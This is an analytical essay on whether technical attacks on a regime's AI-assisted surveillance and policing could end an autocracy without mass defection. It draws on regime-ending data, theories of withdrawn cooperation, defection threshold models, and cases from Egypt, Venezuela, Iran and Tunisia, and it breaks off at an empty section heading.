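# Can attacks on AI enforcement systems end an autocracy without mass defection?

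## What counts as the end of an autocracy

An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Roughly 40 per cent of the world's countries fitted that description when Geddes, Wright and Frantz published *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), a study of about 200 dictatorial regimes since the Second World War. Autocrats depend on police to make arrests, clerks to keep files, soldiers to fire when ordered, and a public that pays its taxes and goes to work. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue in *Going, going, gone?* that rule ultimately requires this compliance, and that a government cannot govern if its subjects refuse to follow orders.

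Some rulers now use cameras, databases and artificial intelligence for part of their surveillance and policing. Could an attack on these systems end an autocracy while its soldiers and officials stayed loyal? The question had little point when rulers relied on informers and card files. The answer depends heavily on what "end" means.

A regime is the group that holds power and the rules by which it chooses its leaders. It is distinct from any single leader and from the state, meaning the ministries, courts and armed forces that a new group can inherit. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, list the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They distinguish regimes by who can become leader and whose interests can limit him. By that standard, Bolivia had three regimes between 1964 and 1979, although serving or former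 officers ruled throughout, because the factions and parties behind the president changed in 1969 and 1971. Mexico's regime stayed the same when its ruling party passed the presidency from a general to a civilian lawyer.

The enforcement system is the people, equipment and software a regime uses to watch, identify, punish and censor. Most of its work is preventive. Security agencies try to break up plots before anyone acts on them, and they spend much of their effort on the regime's own officers, party officials and senior civil servants, as Geddes and colleagues point out. Many dictatorships can't afford to spy on ordinary people through informers, though the internet has made spying on them more feasible. An attack on the system could therefore keep a ruler from monitoring his generals as well as dissidents.

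### Four events that are easy to confuse

The simplest change is a leader's exit, which can leave the regime in place. When extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from the same inner circle, took over and the regime survived. The killing of Iran's leader in 2026 counts only as a leader's exit unless the ruling group or its rules also changed.

Geddes and colleagues record the end of a regime when any of three things happens. The regime's side may lose a competitive election and let the winner take office. A coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion may oust the government, provided that a government with different rules for choosing leaders and policies replaces it. Or the ruling group may itself change the basic rules so much that a different set of people can lead or make decisions. After the Shah fell in 1979, for example, a clerical regime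 replaced Iran's monarchy.

State collapse means that nobody governs. The data set codes countries without a central government separately. One example is Afghanistan, which descended into warlordism after its communist regime fell. Finally, a transition to democracy requires a fairly elected government to take power, as happened in Mexico after the opposition beat the ruling party in the 2000 election.

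An autocratic leader's fall often doesn't end the regime or bring democracy. Geddes and colleagues found that, in the period the data cover, only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Regimes also last about twice as long as their leaders.

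### How autocratic regimes have ended since 1946

The 2018 book gives the share of regimes that ended in each way between 1946 and 2010, and describes whose participation each one takes.

| How the regime ended | Share | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 35% | A few officers, whose subordinates usually obey |
| Election | 26% | Often close to half of the adult population, at little cost to each voter |
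| Popular uprising | 17% | Many civilians, generally unarmed |
| Insurgency | 8% | Substantial numbers of armed rebels, sometimes for years |
| Rule change by insiders | 8% | The ruling group itself |
| Foreign imposition | 4% | A foreign power |
| Dissolution of the state | 2% | Varies: the state breaks up, merges into another or loses control of its territory |

Coups, the largest category, take only a handful of defectors, and they succeed because everyone below those defectors keeps following orders. Many autocracies have therefore ended without mass defection. An ending in which nobody inside the regime turned against it would be new. Foreign imposition comes closest to that, and it is rare. The table has no row for technical attacks. If one contributed to any of these endings, it did so as part of something else, such as an invasion or an uprising.

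Insiders also dominate in counts of ousted leaders. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1945 and 2002, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes of ruling bodies and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. According to Reason's *The Political Economy of Ending Tyranny*, coups removed 205, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16, while 30 left under public pressure to democratize.

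That share probably overstates the danger from insiders today. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and counted every kind of exit, including constitutional ones. Coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10 per cent in the last decade of their data. The proportion who left amid revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War. In 2022 Chin, Song and Wright, in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, called mass uprisings the most common way of toppling a dictatorship, although they occur in fewer than 4 per cent of the years that countries spend under autocratic rule. This shift matters for attacks on enforcement systems because a crowd has to get past the police, informers and censors in the open, perhaps for months, while coup plotters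 have to escape detection for a while and then move fast.

The way a regime falls is also correlated with what follows it. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or invaders were followed by democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences between these countries, so the gap may partly reflect which kinds of regime have to be forced out. A regime that fell to sabotage would presumably count as a forced ending, so estimates of the chance of democracy afterward should start from the lower rate.

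### Egypt in 2011

Egypt shows that the four events need not happen together. Mass demonstrations, most of them nonviolent, forced Mubarak to resign in 2011. Geddes and colleagues do not count his resignation as the end of the regime, which they date from the officers' coup of 1952. Mubarak was its fourth dictator, and the officer corps that had sustained all four stayed in control after he left. They code the regime as ending in 2012, when the officers' candidate lost a presidential election. Democracy then lasted until a military coup in 2013, and the state never collapsed during these changes.

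Gleditsch and colleagues hold that limits on political competition prevented open democratic elections after Mubarak. They see important short-term effects in the same events, but no change of regime or institutions. The disagreement seems to be about how much power the officers really gave up in 2012. The formal test favours Geddes and colleagues, since an opponent won and took office. But the coup a year later is a good reason for doubt, because it suggests that the officers had kept the means to take power back.

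Either way, the events of 2011 alone removed Egypt's leader but did not end its autocracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz mention that some scholars think the Egyptian army resisted calls for a brutal crackdown because it was relatively professional. If they are right, soldiers withheld the cooperation Mubarak needed most, and the immediate result was military rule. To end an autocracy, a cyberattack would have to bring about more change than Egypt saw that year.

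### Venezuela after Maduro

On 3 January 2026, more than 150 US aircraft entered Venezuelan territory, and US forces bombed several sites in and around Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro (ABC Color, *Figuras chavistas levantan la voz contra el 'delcysmo'*, 2026). Venezuela's top court then ordered Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez to take over as president, which she did on 5 January (Caracol Radio, *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?*, 2026). Maduro faces drug trafficking charges in New York, which he denies. Rodríguez's court-allowed term expired in July, but she remains head of state (Los Angeles Times, *Hegseth is in Venezuela to meet interim leaders*, 2026).

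In early December 2026, Venezuela still had no date for a presidential election. *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026), produced by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports the steps that an unnamed senior US official described in October. The top court would be renewed first, then the electoral council, and then the presidency would be declared vacant, which would open a six-month window for calling a vote. María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, returned from exile on 25 October and wants an election in 2027.

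Venezuela has lost a leader but has not become a democracy. The state has not collapsed either, since its courts, parliament and army still function. It is harder to say whether the regime has ended. According to El Espectador's *La captura de Maduro abrió una nueva etapa*, much of the chavista apparatus remains in place. Rodríguez was Maduro's deputy, her brother Jorge heads the National Assembly, and the electoral council is the one that endorsed Maduro's disputed victory in 2024. When a successor comes from the ousted leader's inner circle, Geddes and colleagues record a change of leader within the same regime.

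There is a serious case that the old regime has ended. Elías Jaua, a former vice-president under Chávez, told the news agency EFE that a foreign power has supervised Venezuelan politics since the raid, and that the interim government no longer honours basic principles of Chávez's project, such as full sovereignty over natural resources. Jaua has a quarrel with Rodríguez, but outsiders make a similar point. Jon Lee Anderson wrote in The New Yorker that "everyone knows" the Americans in Caracas "are running the country", in a profile quoted in The Rio Times' *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026). Under the rules above, a regime can end when a different group gains the power to choose major policies, and Washington's role in oil and the electoral timetable looks something like that. The army has changed too. *Delcy Rodríguez reconfiguró casi todo el mando militar territorial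 en Venezuela* (Barráez, 2026) found that only one of the 29 heads of regional defence zones still held the post he had before the raid. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because dictators tend to interfere with military commands early in their tenure, and a new leader who does so may be securing the old regime for herself.

On balance, the Venezuelan regime outlasted Maduro, at least until early December 2026, though under heavy foreign constraint. A fair election won by the opposition, followed by a handover of power, would show clearly that the autocracy had ended. The case is useful here because the attack was about as direct as an outside attack can be short of an invasion, and the institutions beneath Maduro kept working under his deputy.

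### Three tests

Defection means that people a regime relies on withdraw their cooperation, in ways ranging from shirking to changing sides. It becomes mass defection when enough people do it that orders are not carried out. Technical subversion means covertly leaking from, disabling, manipulating or hijacking a regime's technical systems.

Chin and colleagues insist on a distinction that helps to compare the two: the capability to repress is one thing and the willingness to do it another. In Iraq in 1958 the king's government mobilized troops to support the king of Jordan, and they marched on Baghdad and overthrew the monarchy instead. Those units were perfectly capable. Defection takes away willingness, while technical subversion for the most part takes away capability, and whether the second loss can stand in for the first is the matter in dispute. Three tests divide it up:

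1. Could technical subversion end a regime alone? To pass, an attack would have to put the ruling group out of power, or change who may rule, while soldiers, police and officials went on obeying. It would then be a full substitute for defection.
2. Could it do the particular job that defection does, which is to leave orders unexecuted? An attack passes if arrests, censorship and crowd control stop on the scale that a mass refusal would produce, even if somebody else then has to take power.
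3. Could it only help others to end a regime? An outage (a period in which the attacked system does not work for the regime) might let a crowd gather, and a leak might persuade an officer to resign. Such an attack is a complement: it adds to the effect of defection and achieves little without it.

Real cases will be hard to classify. When President Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria sought a fifth term in 2019, huge street protests followed, and he promised to resign by the end of April. The army then pressed for a constitutional finding that he was unfit to rule, and he resigned the next day. One can call the army decisive, or say that it would never have moved without the protests. Gleditsch and colleagues compare the problem to doctors' disagreements over a patient's underlying cause of death. In each case of technical subversion, it helps to ask whether the regime would have survived if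 its machines had kept working, and whether it would have survived if its personnel had stayed loyal. If the answer to the second question is yes, the attack did not end the regime alone.

How long an outage must last also depends on how the regime is overthrown. Coups typically take a day or two, according to *How Dictatorships Work*, while popular uprisings last from a few days to many months. A one-night outage could be long enough for a coup, but an outage that replaced months of refusal to carry out orders would have to last for months while the regime worked to repair the damage.

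## How withdrawn cooperation brings a regime down

A ruler whose soldiers stop obeying him can be out of office within days, even though he still has his tanks, files and prisons. The idea that rule depends on obedience is almost five centuries old.

Around 1548, when he was about eighteen, the French law student Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant depends on his subjects' cooperation. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and asked where the tyrant would find enough eyes to spy on his subjects, or arms to beat them, if they did not supply them. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, in Harry Kurz's 1942 English translation. La Boétie thought nobody had to lay hands on the tyrant, who would fall under his own weight like a great statue that has lost its pedestal.

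Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent action, started from the same premise. In passages of his *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980) that the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016) has republished, he reasons that a ruler has no more power in his own body and mind than anybody else, so his power must come from society, and one can find out where. Sharp had already named six sources in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), extracts of which the Albert Einstein Institution makes available:

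1. Authority: people accept, without compulsion, that the ruler has a right to command them.
2. Human resources: the number of people who obey or assist him, their share of the population, and the way they organize.
3. Skills and knowledge: what those people can do, measured against what he needs.
4. Intangible factors: habits of submission, and any faith, ideology or sense of mission that people share.
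5. Material resources: how far he controls property, money, the economy, communications and transport.
6. Sanctions: the punishments he can use against his subjects and against other rulers.

Rulers rarely if ever have all six sources of power in full, or lack them all, and the supply varies constantly. Sharp held that a ruler's power rises and falls with this supply.

*Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin 1989) summarizes Sharp's argument that each of the six sources of a ruler's power depends on the obedience of subjects. Sanctions depend on it too, since a prison sentence takes a policeman, a judge and a guard. People obey out of habit, fear, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference or a lack of confidence in themselves, but Sharp did not think any of these made obedience inevitable. To weaken the ruler, subjects have to act on their refusal, since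 grumbling alone does no harm.

Kate McGuinness notes in *Gene Sharp's theory of power* (1993) that Sharp counted submission out of terror as consent, though one might object that a frightened person has not consented to anything. If consent includes such submission, it means little more than compliance, and the claim that rulers need it is almost true by definition. One can still test whether people are able to stop complying without facing consequences they are unwilling to bear, and whether it hurts the ruler when they do.

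### Rulers who need less from their subjects

Several critics doubt that refusing to cooperate always hurts a ruler. McGuinness reports a 1975 argument by Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer that a ruler may want only a territory or its resources. If few people live there, he can drive them out or kill them, and their refusal to cooperate does not hurt him. In a crowded country, he can bring in enough men to outnumber the inhabitants. Outside income also makes a ruler less dependent on his subjects. One who lives off an oilfield or a foreign subsidy can survive a tax strike, though he still needs people to pump the oil, move the money and guard both.

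Ralph Summy generalizes the point in a chapter that the Metta Center (2021) has put online. A ruler can be as ruthless as he likes toward a group from which he needs nothing, so the group has to work through people he does need. Johan Galtung, the Norwegian peace researcher, called this "the great chain of nonviolence". Summy's example is the Vietnam War. The Vietnamese communists had no leverage over the US government, which depended on its own voters, soldiers and students, and Summy credits these Americans' opposition with ending the war. That seems too strong, because communist forces were fighting the Americans throughout, but the example shows how pressure can reach a ruler through people far from his victims.

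Rulers have long used foreign troops to deal with disobedience at home. La Boétie, drawing on Xenophon, wrote that bad kings hire foreigners for their wars because they dare not arm people they have wronged. Troops from the same state can serve this purpose if they don't share a language with the people they control. By Summy's account, when prisoners at the Soviet labour camp of Vorkuta went on strike in 1953, sympathetic Russian guards slipped in supplies and spread leaflets between the camps. Soldiers from eastern republics who spoke no Russian then replaced them, and the strike eventually collapsed as food and fuel ran short.

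The objection about a loyal minority goes back to La Boétie. He wrote that five or six favourites share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred profit under them, and the six hundred maintain six thousand who run provinces and finances. The chain eventually ties millions to the tyrant, until almost as many people gain from tyranny as would welcome liberty. If so, a nation cannot simply resolve to serve no more, because a large part of it does not want to stop serving. Koen Koch updated the argument in 1984, claiming that so much power accumulates in the machinery of the state that a ruler could lose popular support with little effect. Martin replies that the subjects in Sharp's theory include the police, soldiers and officials who run that machinery, and that a ruler needs their consent as well.

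This reply saves the theory by narrowing it. La Boétie addressed a whole people, but the claim that survives the objections is that a ruler depends on the smaller number who do his work, wherever they come from. McGuinness points out that in an occupied country the occupier depends on his own supporters, so the inhabitants have no consent to withdraw. Still, none of these critics describes a ruler who needs nobody, although machines that did the work of soldiers and clerks would bring a ruler closer to that.

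Martin also thinks Sharp makes withdrawal sound easier than it is. Workers could in principle walk off the job, but status, pay, sex and ethnicity divide them, the mass media may mislead them, and the regime may have tied some of them to it through favours, corruption or involvement in repressing a minority.

### Forms of defection

People can withdraw cooperation in quite different ways, and a ruler can live with some of them for years.

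| Form | What people do | What the ruler loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shirking | Arrive late, search badly, look away, report success | Effort and reliable information, often without knowing it |
| Refusing an order | Stay at their posts but openly decline to shoot, arrest or censor | That operation, and the assumption that others will obey |
| Desertion | Leave for good | Manpower, skills and sometimes weapons |
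| Changing sides | Put their units, files or offices at the opposition's service | All that a deserter takes, which his opponents now gain |
| Split at the top | Ministers or generals move to replace him | Undisputed command over everyone below them |
| Strikes | Officials stop administering, and citizens stop working or paying | Revenue, services and the records he governs with |

Shirking is the safest of these for those who do it because it is hard to prove. In 1989 the Chinese leadership's first deployment of troops against the Tiananmen Square protests failed amid confusion, shirking and insubordination, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025). An open refusal is riskier, but other soldiers learn more from it. Some historians trace the success of the Russian Revolution of 1917 to the Volynsky Regiment, an elite guards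 unit whose soldiers turned against killing civilians. The mutiny spread quickly once nearby regiments would not fire on the mutineers.

A soldier who deserts leaves the ruler with one fewer soldier. If he changes sides, the opposition also gains one, so the difference between the two sides shifts by two. An organized group that changes sides brings its weapons and chain of command. The political scientist Kara Kingma Neu (2018) gives the example of the Philippines, where students, professionals, opposition politicians and religious leaders protested together against President Ferdinand Marcos. A reformist faction of the military joined them, and Marcos left the country.

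A split among a regime's leaders can remove a ruler with little visible disobedience. Gleditsch and colleagues describe how members of East Germany's Politburo planned to remove their leader, Erich Honecker, because his hard line against protesters was alienating Moscow. Honecker voted for his own dismissal, in keeping with the Politburo's tradition of unanimity. In Zimbabwe in 2017, the officers who moved against President Robert Mugabe insisted that they were not staging a coup. They offered him a safe retirement if he resigned and threatened him with impeachment if he did not. Mugabe resigned, and his party continued to govern.

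Strikes can cut a ruler's income and disrupt the administration. Gleditsch and colleagues expect mass refusal in cities to harm a government more than an insurgency in a remote province, because cities usually supply most of the revenue. Ne Win ruled Burma for 19 years despite many rebellions in its outlying regions, and resigned in 1988 during a largely nonviolent uprising. He may have had other reasons to resign, but the rebellions had not noticeably threatened him.

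### Why defection is sudden

Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) offers a reason why some major revolutions took everyone by surprise. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this difference between what people say in public and what they want preference falsification. The government therefore looks unshakeable, but its support can collapse if the opposition appears to grow slightly, perhaps after a trivial event. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran added that hiding one's views is a burden that varies by person and setting, so some people will presumably drop the pretence well before others.

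The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already quantified this kind of variation by defining a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he did. Instigators, who will riot alone, have a threshold of 0 per cent. Respectable citizens with much to lose may need to see 80 or 90 per cent join, and Granovetter assigned 100 per cent to those who would never join.

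The same reasoning applies to officers deciding whether to obey. Suppose a ruler orders ten of them, A to J, to clear a square by force. Each can see how many others have refused, and will refuse once that number reaches his own threshold. The table gives two sets of thresholds that differ only for B.

| Officer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
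| Bold B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Cautious B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

If B is bold, A refuses unprompted, B refuses after seeing one refusal, C after seeing two, and so on until J sees nine and all ten have refused. If B is cautious, A refuses alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two refusals. The ruler then faces one court-martial instead of a mutiny, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A survey of the officers' attitudes would hardly distinguish the two groups, even if everyone answered honestly.

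Let F(r) be the number of officers whose threshold is r or lower. If r officers have refused, F(r) will have refused at the next step, and the process stops when F(r) = r. With a bold B, F(r) is r + 1 for every r from 0 to 9, so all ten officers end up refusing. With a cautious B, F(1) = 1, and refusals stop after the first. But F(2) = 3, F(3) = 4 and so on, so if a second officer refused for any reason, the rest would follow.

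False information alone could be enough to make refusals spread. If a cautious B wrongly believes that two colleagues have refused, he refuses too. Now A and B really have refused, so C follows, and eventually the whole group refuses. The ruler can also exploit the way refusals depend on earlier ones. If he quietly arrests A the night before, nobody refuses, even if B is bold. If he fails to catch A but transfers E, only four people refuse.

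Real officers cannot see everyone, and their thresholds can change in an afternoon if the crowd grows or a commander orders live fire. Some colleagues also influence them far more than others. The sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin found an extreme case in Tunisia, where President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fell in January 2011. Gallopin reconstructed the events hour by hour from interviews, press accounts and a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation. The leader of an elite force protecting the Interior Ministry contacted the heads of similar units with messages that were by turns enigmatic, emphatic and misleading. The units followed his lead one after another, and Ben Ali, left without protection, fled with his family.

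In Gallopin's account, the regime's collapse must first look imminent, usually because protests are large and persistent. Soldiers then look for clues to what their peers will do, sometimes relying on scant or false information. Finally, when demonstrators are overrunning the security forces and killing seems unavoidable, soldiers side one by one with the ruler or against him. They want to avoid a massacre and a fight within their own ranks, and each fears ending up on a different side from the rest.

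Kuran's explanation relies on citizens who secretly want change, but Gallopin argues that soldiers can defect without any hidden grievance, and he warns against reading defection mainly as a symptom of long-standing discontent. Neu gives discontent more weight, as her findings on how rulers manage their armies show. The two views may be compatible, since resentment could lower officers' thresholds for defecting over years, while events on the day determine whether anyone moves first. Even a detailed study of one country cannot settle how much each contributes.

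### How rulers guard against it

Rulers take precautions against being removed by their own officers, which political scientists call coup-proofing. A common one is to create rival forces. Max Margulies and Emily Stranger explain in Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026) that the Iranian regime set up the Revolutionary Guards after the 1979 revolution to protect itself from the Shah's loyalists and armed opponents. The Guards have a paramilitary organization, the Basij, which often recruits through intelligence officials' personal networks. The regular army relies on conscripts, and the regime seems hesitant to use it against protesters.

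That arrangement held during the protests from late December 2025 to mid-January 2026. The authorities acknowledged several thousand deaths, while other reports put the toll in the tens of thousands. Margulies and Stranger saw no sign that the army's support had weakened significantly. They also mention, without confirming, online reports that the regime bussed in allied militias from Iraq.

Margulies and Stranger cite research by one of them on more than 36,000 protest days worldwide between 1997 and 2015, which found no difference between conscript and volunteer armies in their use of violent repression. Governments often exempt or exclude groups they distrust from service, and they can choose which unit to send. So conscripts who share a background with the crowd do not reliably refuse to shoot, though the comparison covers armies as a whole and is weak evidence about the rare occasions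 when a regime is close to falling.

Privileges discourage refusal. Parallel forces often receive better funding, equipment and training than the army, and officers who have taken part in corruption or repression have reasons to fear a successor. La Boétie compared the ruler's use of some subjects against others to splitting wood with a wedge of the same wood. But he also wrote that tyrants ruin their favourites sooner or later, and that few who grew rich under one kept their fortunes. An officer who believes this has less reason to risk his life for his current privileges.

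Purges remove people like A in the example, and surveillance of the regime's own officers helps the ruler find them. Even when surveillance uncovers no plot, it probably keeps officers from learning how many of their colleagues would refuse an order to fire, because an officer who suspects that someone is listening will not ask. That helps the ruler as long as officers obey, but he does not know the number either, so a refusal can surprise him. If soldiers decide in the final hours by watching one another, as Gallopin thinks they did in Tunis, the surveillance files may contain no warning.

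All these precautions face the same problem, which is that a force strong enough to protect the ruler from the army and the crowd is also strong enough to remove him. La Boétie claimed that Roman emperors were killed by their own archers more often than they were saved by their guards. But a weak guard cannot protect the ruler. If he divides his forces and promotes officers for loyalty, he damages them as fighting organizations, and Neu finds that this breeds the disloyalty he fears. Officers who can no longer do their job properly are more likely to abandon him when civil resistance begins. Measures that reduce the risk of a coup may therefore make the army more likely to stand aside during an uprising.

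### What a substitute would have to match

An attack on a regime's machines could replace defection only if it had the same effects on the ruler. Four properties of defection make this condition hard to meet.

Defection spreads without anyone directing it or arguing for it, because each refusal makes the next one safer. Technical failures can also spread, but only between connected systems. Refusal can spread between a barracks and a tax office that share no equipment, provided people in both can tell who is winning.

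Open defection is also hard to reverse. An officer who has publicly refused an order can expect punishment if the ruler survives, so he has a strong reason to help bring the ruler down. A shirker, however, can go back to work and deny everything. After the first deployment failed in Beijing in 1989, the troops withdrew, and Deng Xiaoping sent a decisive signal to crush the protests. The army put soldiers from remote regions through intense indoctrination and brought them in, which created a shared expectation that the protesters would fail. An outage is more like shirking than mutiny in this respect, because the regime's engineers can repair the damage and have every reason to hurry as long as they remain loyal.

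Defection is difficult for a ruler to explain away. Gleditsch and colleagues argue that dissent shows citizens and elites that some people are unwilling to comply. Refusal by the ruler's own guards is stronger evidence, since they know the regime from inside and risk more than most. A ruler whose cameras or databases fail can conceal the failure or blame a foreign enemy. Margulies and Stranger note that the Iranian government has long presented protesters as security threats stirred up by outsiders. That story would fit a foreign cyberattack well, but not a mutiny in the Revolutionary Guards.

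Finally, defectors can govern. They bring offices, units and experience of giving orders, which a crowd usually lacks and an outside attacker cannot supply. But Martin points out that the state bureaucracy and armed forces left over from the Shah helped Iran's revolution turn quickly into centralized repression. Neu finds that what follows depends heavily on whether an army defects as a unit. In Mali in 1991, the military leadership arrested President Moussa Traoré and set up a council of 17 officers to run the transition, and the opposition had to force it to admit civilians. In Bangladesh in 1990, junior officers turned against President Hussain Muhammad Ershad while their seniors stayed loyal. The army was too divided to take charge, and a new civilian government brought it under oversight.

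## Whether defection decides the outcome or follows it

A ruler whose soldiers desert him usually falls, but they may desert because they can see that he is falling. If defection brings regimes down, an attack on a regime's AI enforcement systems must either have the same effect as defection or provoke it. If defection mostly follows a collapse that has other causes, loyal soldiers protect a ruler less than they seem to, and an attack only has to produce one of those causes.

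### The record of campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns that peaked between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to end a regime, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. They counted lesser gains, such as replacing a dictator without an election, as limited success. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

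These rates cover campaigns against democracies and foreign occupiers as well as autocracies, and they depend on which failures were recorded. Stephan and Chenoweth concede that their data omit movements that were crushed early. Chin and colleagues show how much such omissions can matter. In NAVCO 2.0, a later version of the same data set, 65 of 99 nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 152 of 327 in NEVER, a broader list that includes many obscure uprisings.

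*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the original count to 2019, and *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) gives a figure for the 199 nonviolent campaigns of 1990 to 2020.

| Count | Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Chenoweth | 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| Chenoweth, finished campaigns | 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
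| NAVCO 2.0, in Chin and colleagues | 1945–2006 | 66% | not given |
| NEVER, in Chin and colleagues | 1945–2013 | 46% | 27% |
| Chenoweth and Cebul | 1990–2020 | 46% | not counted |
| Chenoweth, recent campaigns | 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

The last row is worrying for anyone who hopes mass protest can end an autocracy. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, and 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s. Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* dates the start of the decline to 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab gives a much bleaker figure, with about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy defeated since 2010. The Lab may be counting a narrower class of movement, but it does not explain its count, so the 34 per cent figure is safer to use.

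Chenoweth blames the decline mainly on the campaigns themselves. The average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3 per cent since 2010. Campaigns also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass disobedience. Governments have learned too, such as by infiltrating movements and goading them into violence before they have broad support, but Chenoweth gives that less weight. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that has become better at frightening or dividing potential protesters will face smaller campaigns.

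### An estimate of 46

Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only when security forces showed a large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out the regime's orders. This is close to the meaning of mass defection here, but it omits civil servants. Across 94 nonviolent campaigns, such a defection multiplied the odds of success by about 46, but it had no significant effect across 173 violent campaigns.

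The 46 is easy to misread because it multiplies the odds of success against outright failure. Suppose that without defection, one nonviolent campaign succeeds for every two that fail. With defection, about 23 would succeed for every one that failed.

Security forces defected in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Leaving aside the other variables in the model, a ratio of 46 implies that they defected in only about 2 per cent of the failed ones, which is one or two campaigns at most in a sample of 94. Counting the soldiers who shirked in Beijing in 1989 as defectors could therefore change the estimate considerably. The model also has to separate the effect of defection from those of eight other influences, including sanctions, foreign support and the length of the campaign, which is difficult with only 94 cases.

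Stephan and Chenoweth's own estimate for all 234 campaigns that met with a violent crackdown, including armed ones, was a much smaller but still large 4.4-fold effect.

Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defection by the security forces. In those cases, defection by other groups may have mattered more. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Stephan and Chenoweth suspect that in many of Europe's 1989 revolutions, too, other groups shifted their loyalty while the security forces did not.

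They had also expected nonviolent methods to make soldiers more likely to defect, but their test on 267 campaigns found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, attribute such mixed results partly to measures that combine different kinds of disloyalty. When they separated the kinds, they found that nonviolent campaigns made shirking, public criticism of the regime and the withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns. Unarmed crowds seem to persuade soldiers to stop working for the ruler more readily than to work against him.

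### When the ruler needs the army

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers a narrower situation, the "dictator's endgame", in which a mostly peaceful movement demands that the ruler step down, the police cannot contain it, and he turns to the army. It identifies 40 such cases between 1946 and 2014 and records how the army first responded. The case list gives the following totals.

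| Army's first response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to use large-scale force, or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (of 5 with data) |
| Used large-scale force on the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |

Rulers nearly always fell when the army held back. Most also fell when it opened fire, which counts against the view that a loyal army decides the outcome. The odds of a ruler falling were about four times as high when the army held back as when it fired, close to Stephan and Chenoweth's smaller estimate.

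The comparison probably understates the role of defection because it classifies each case by the army's first response. It counts Mali in 1991 as repression, although the military leadership later arrested the president. It does the same for Venezuela in 1958, although soldiers mutinied after the crackdown and the dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez, fled. Thailand offers clearer cases of a ruler losing office while his troops obeyed him. Soldiers fired on demonstrators there in 1973 and 1992, and both times the king intervened and the military ruler stepped down.

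In all 40 cases the police had already failed, so the list cannot show how often surveillance and arrests kept a ruler from ever needing his army. The newer technical systems mostly do this preventive work.

### Forces loyal to one man

A dictator can prepare for this moment years ahead. Chin and colleagues built an index of how far each dictator has brought the security forces under his personal control. It covers whether he has created a loyal paramilitary force, controls the security apparatus directly, chooses the high command himself, and purges and promotes officers based on personal loyalty. As a dictator's score rises, mass uprisings become less likely, repression becomes harsher when one does break out, and democracy is less likely to follow.

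After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created the Special Republican Guard, put his younger son Qusay in charge and filled it with Sunnis, loyal tribesmen and kin from his home town, Tikrit. These men expected to lose everything if he fell, and they defended him through repeated uprisings in the 1990s.

Chin and colleagues also find that forces of this kind are more likely to suffer defections once a protest is under way. Officers outside the favoured circle have less to lose by leaving, while the favoured units fight on. The forces then split, as they did in Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011, and the result is more likely to be stalemate or civil war than a quick end to the regime. Many soldiers can therefore defect without deciding the outcome if the favoured units stay loyal.

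### Backing the likely winner

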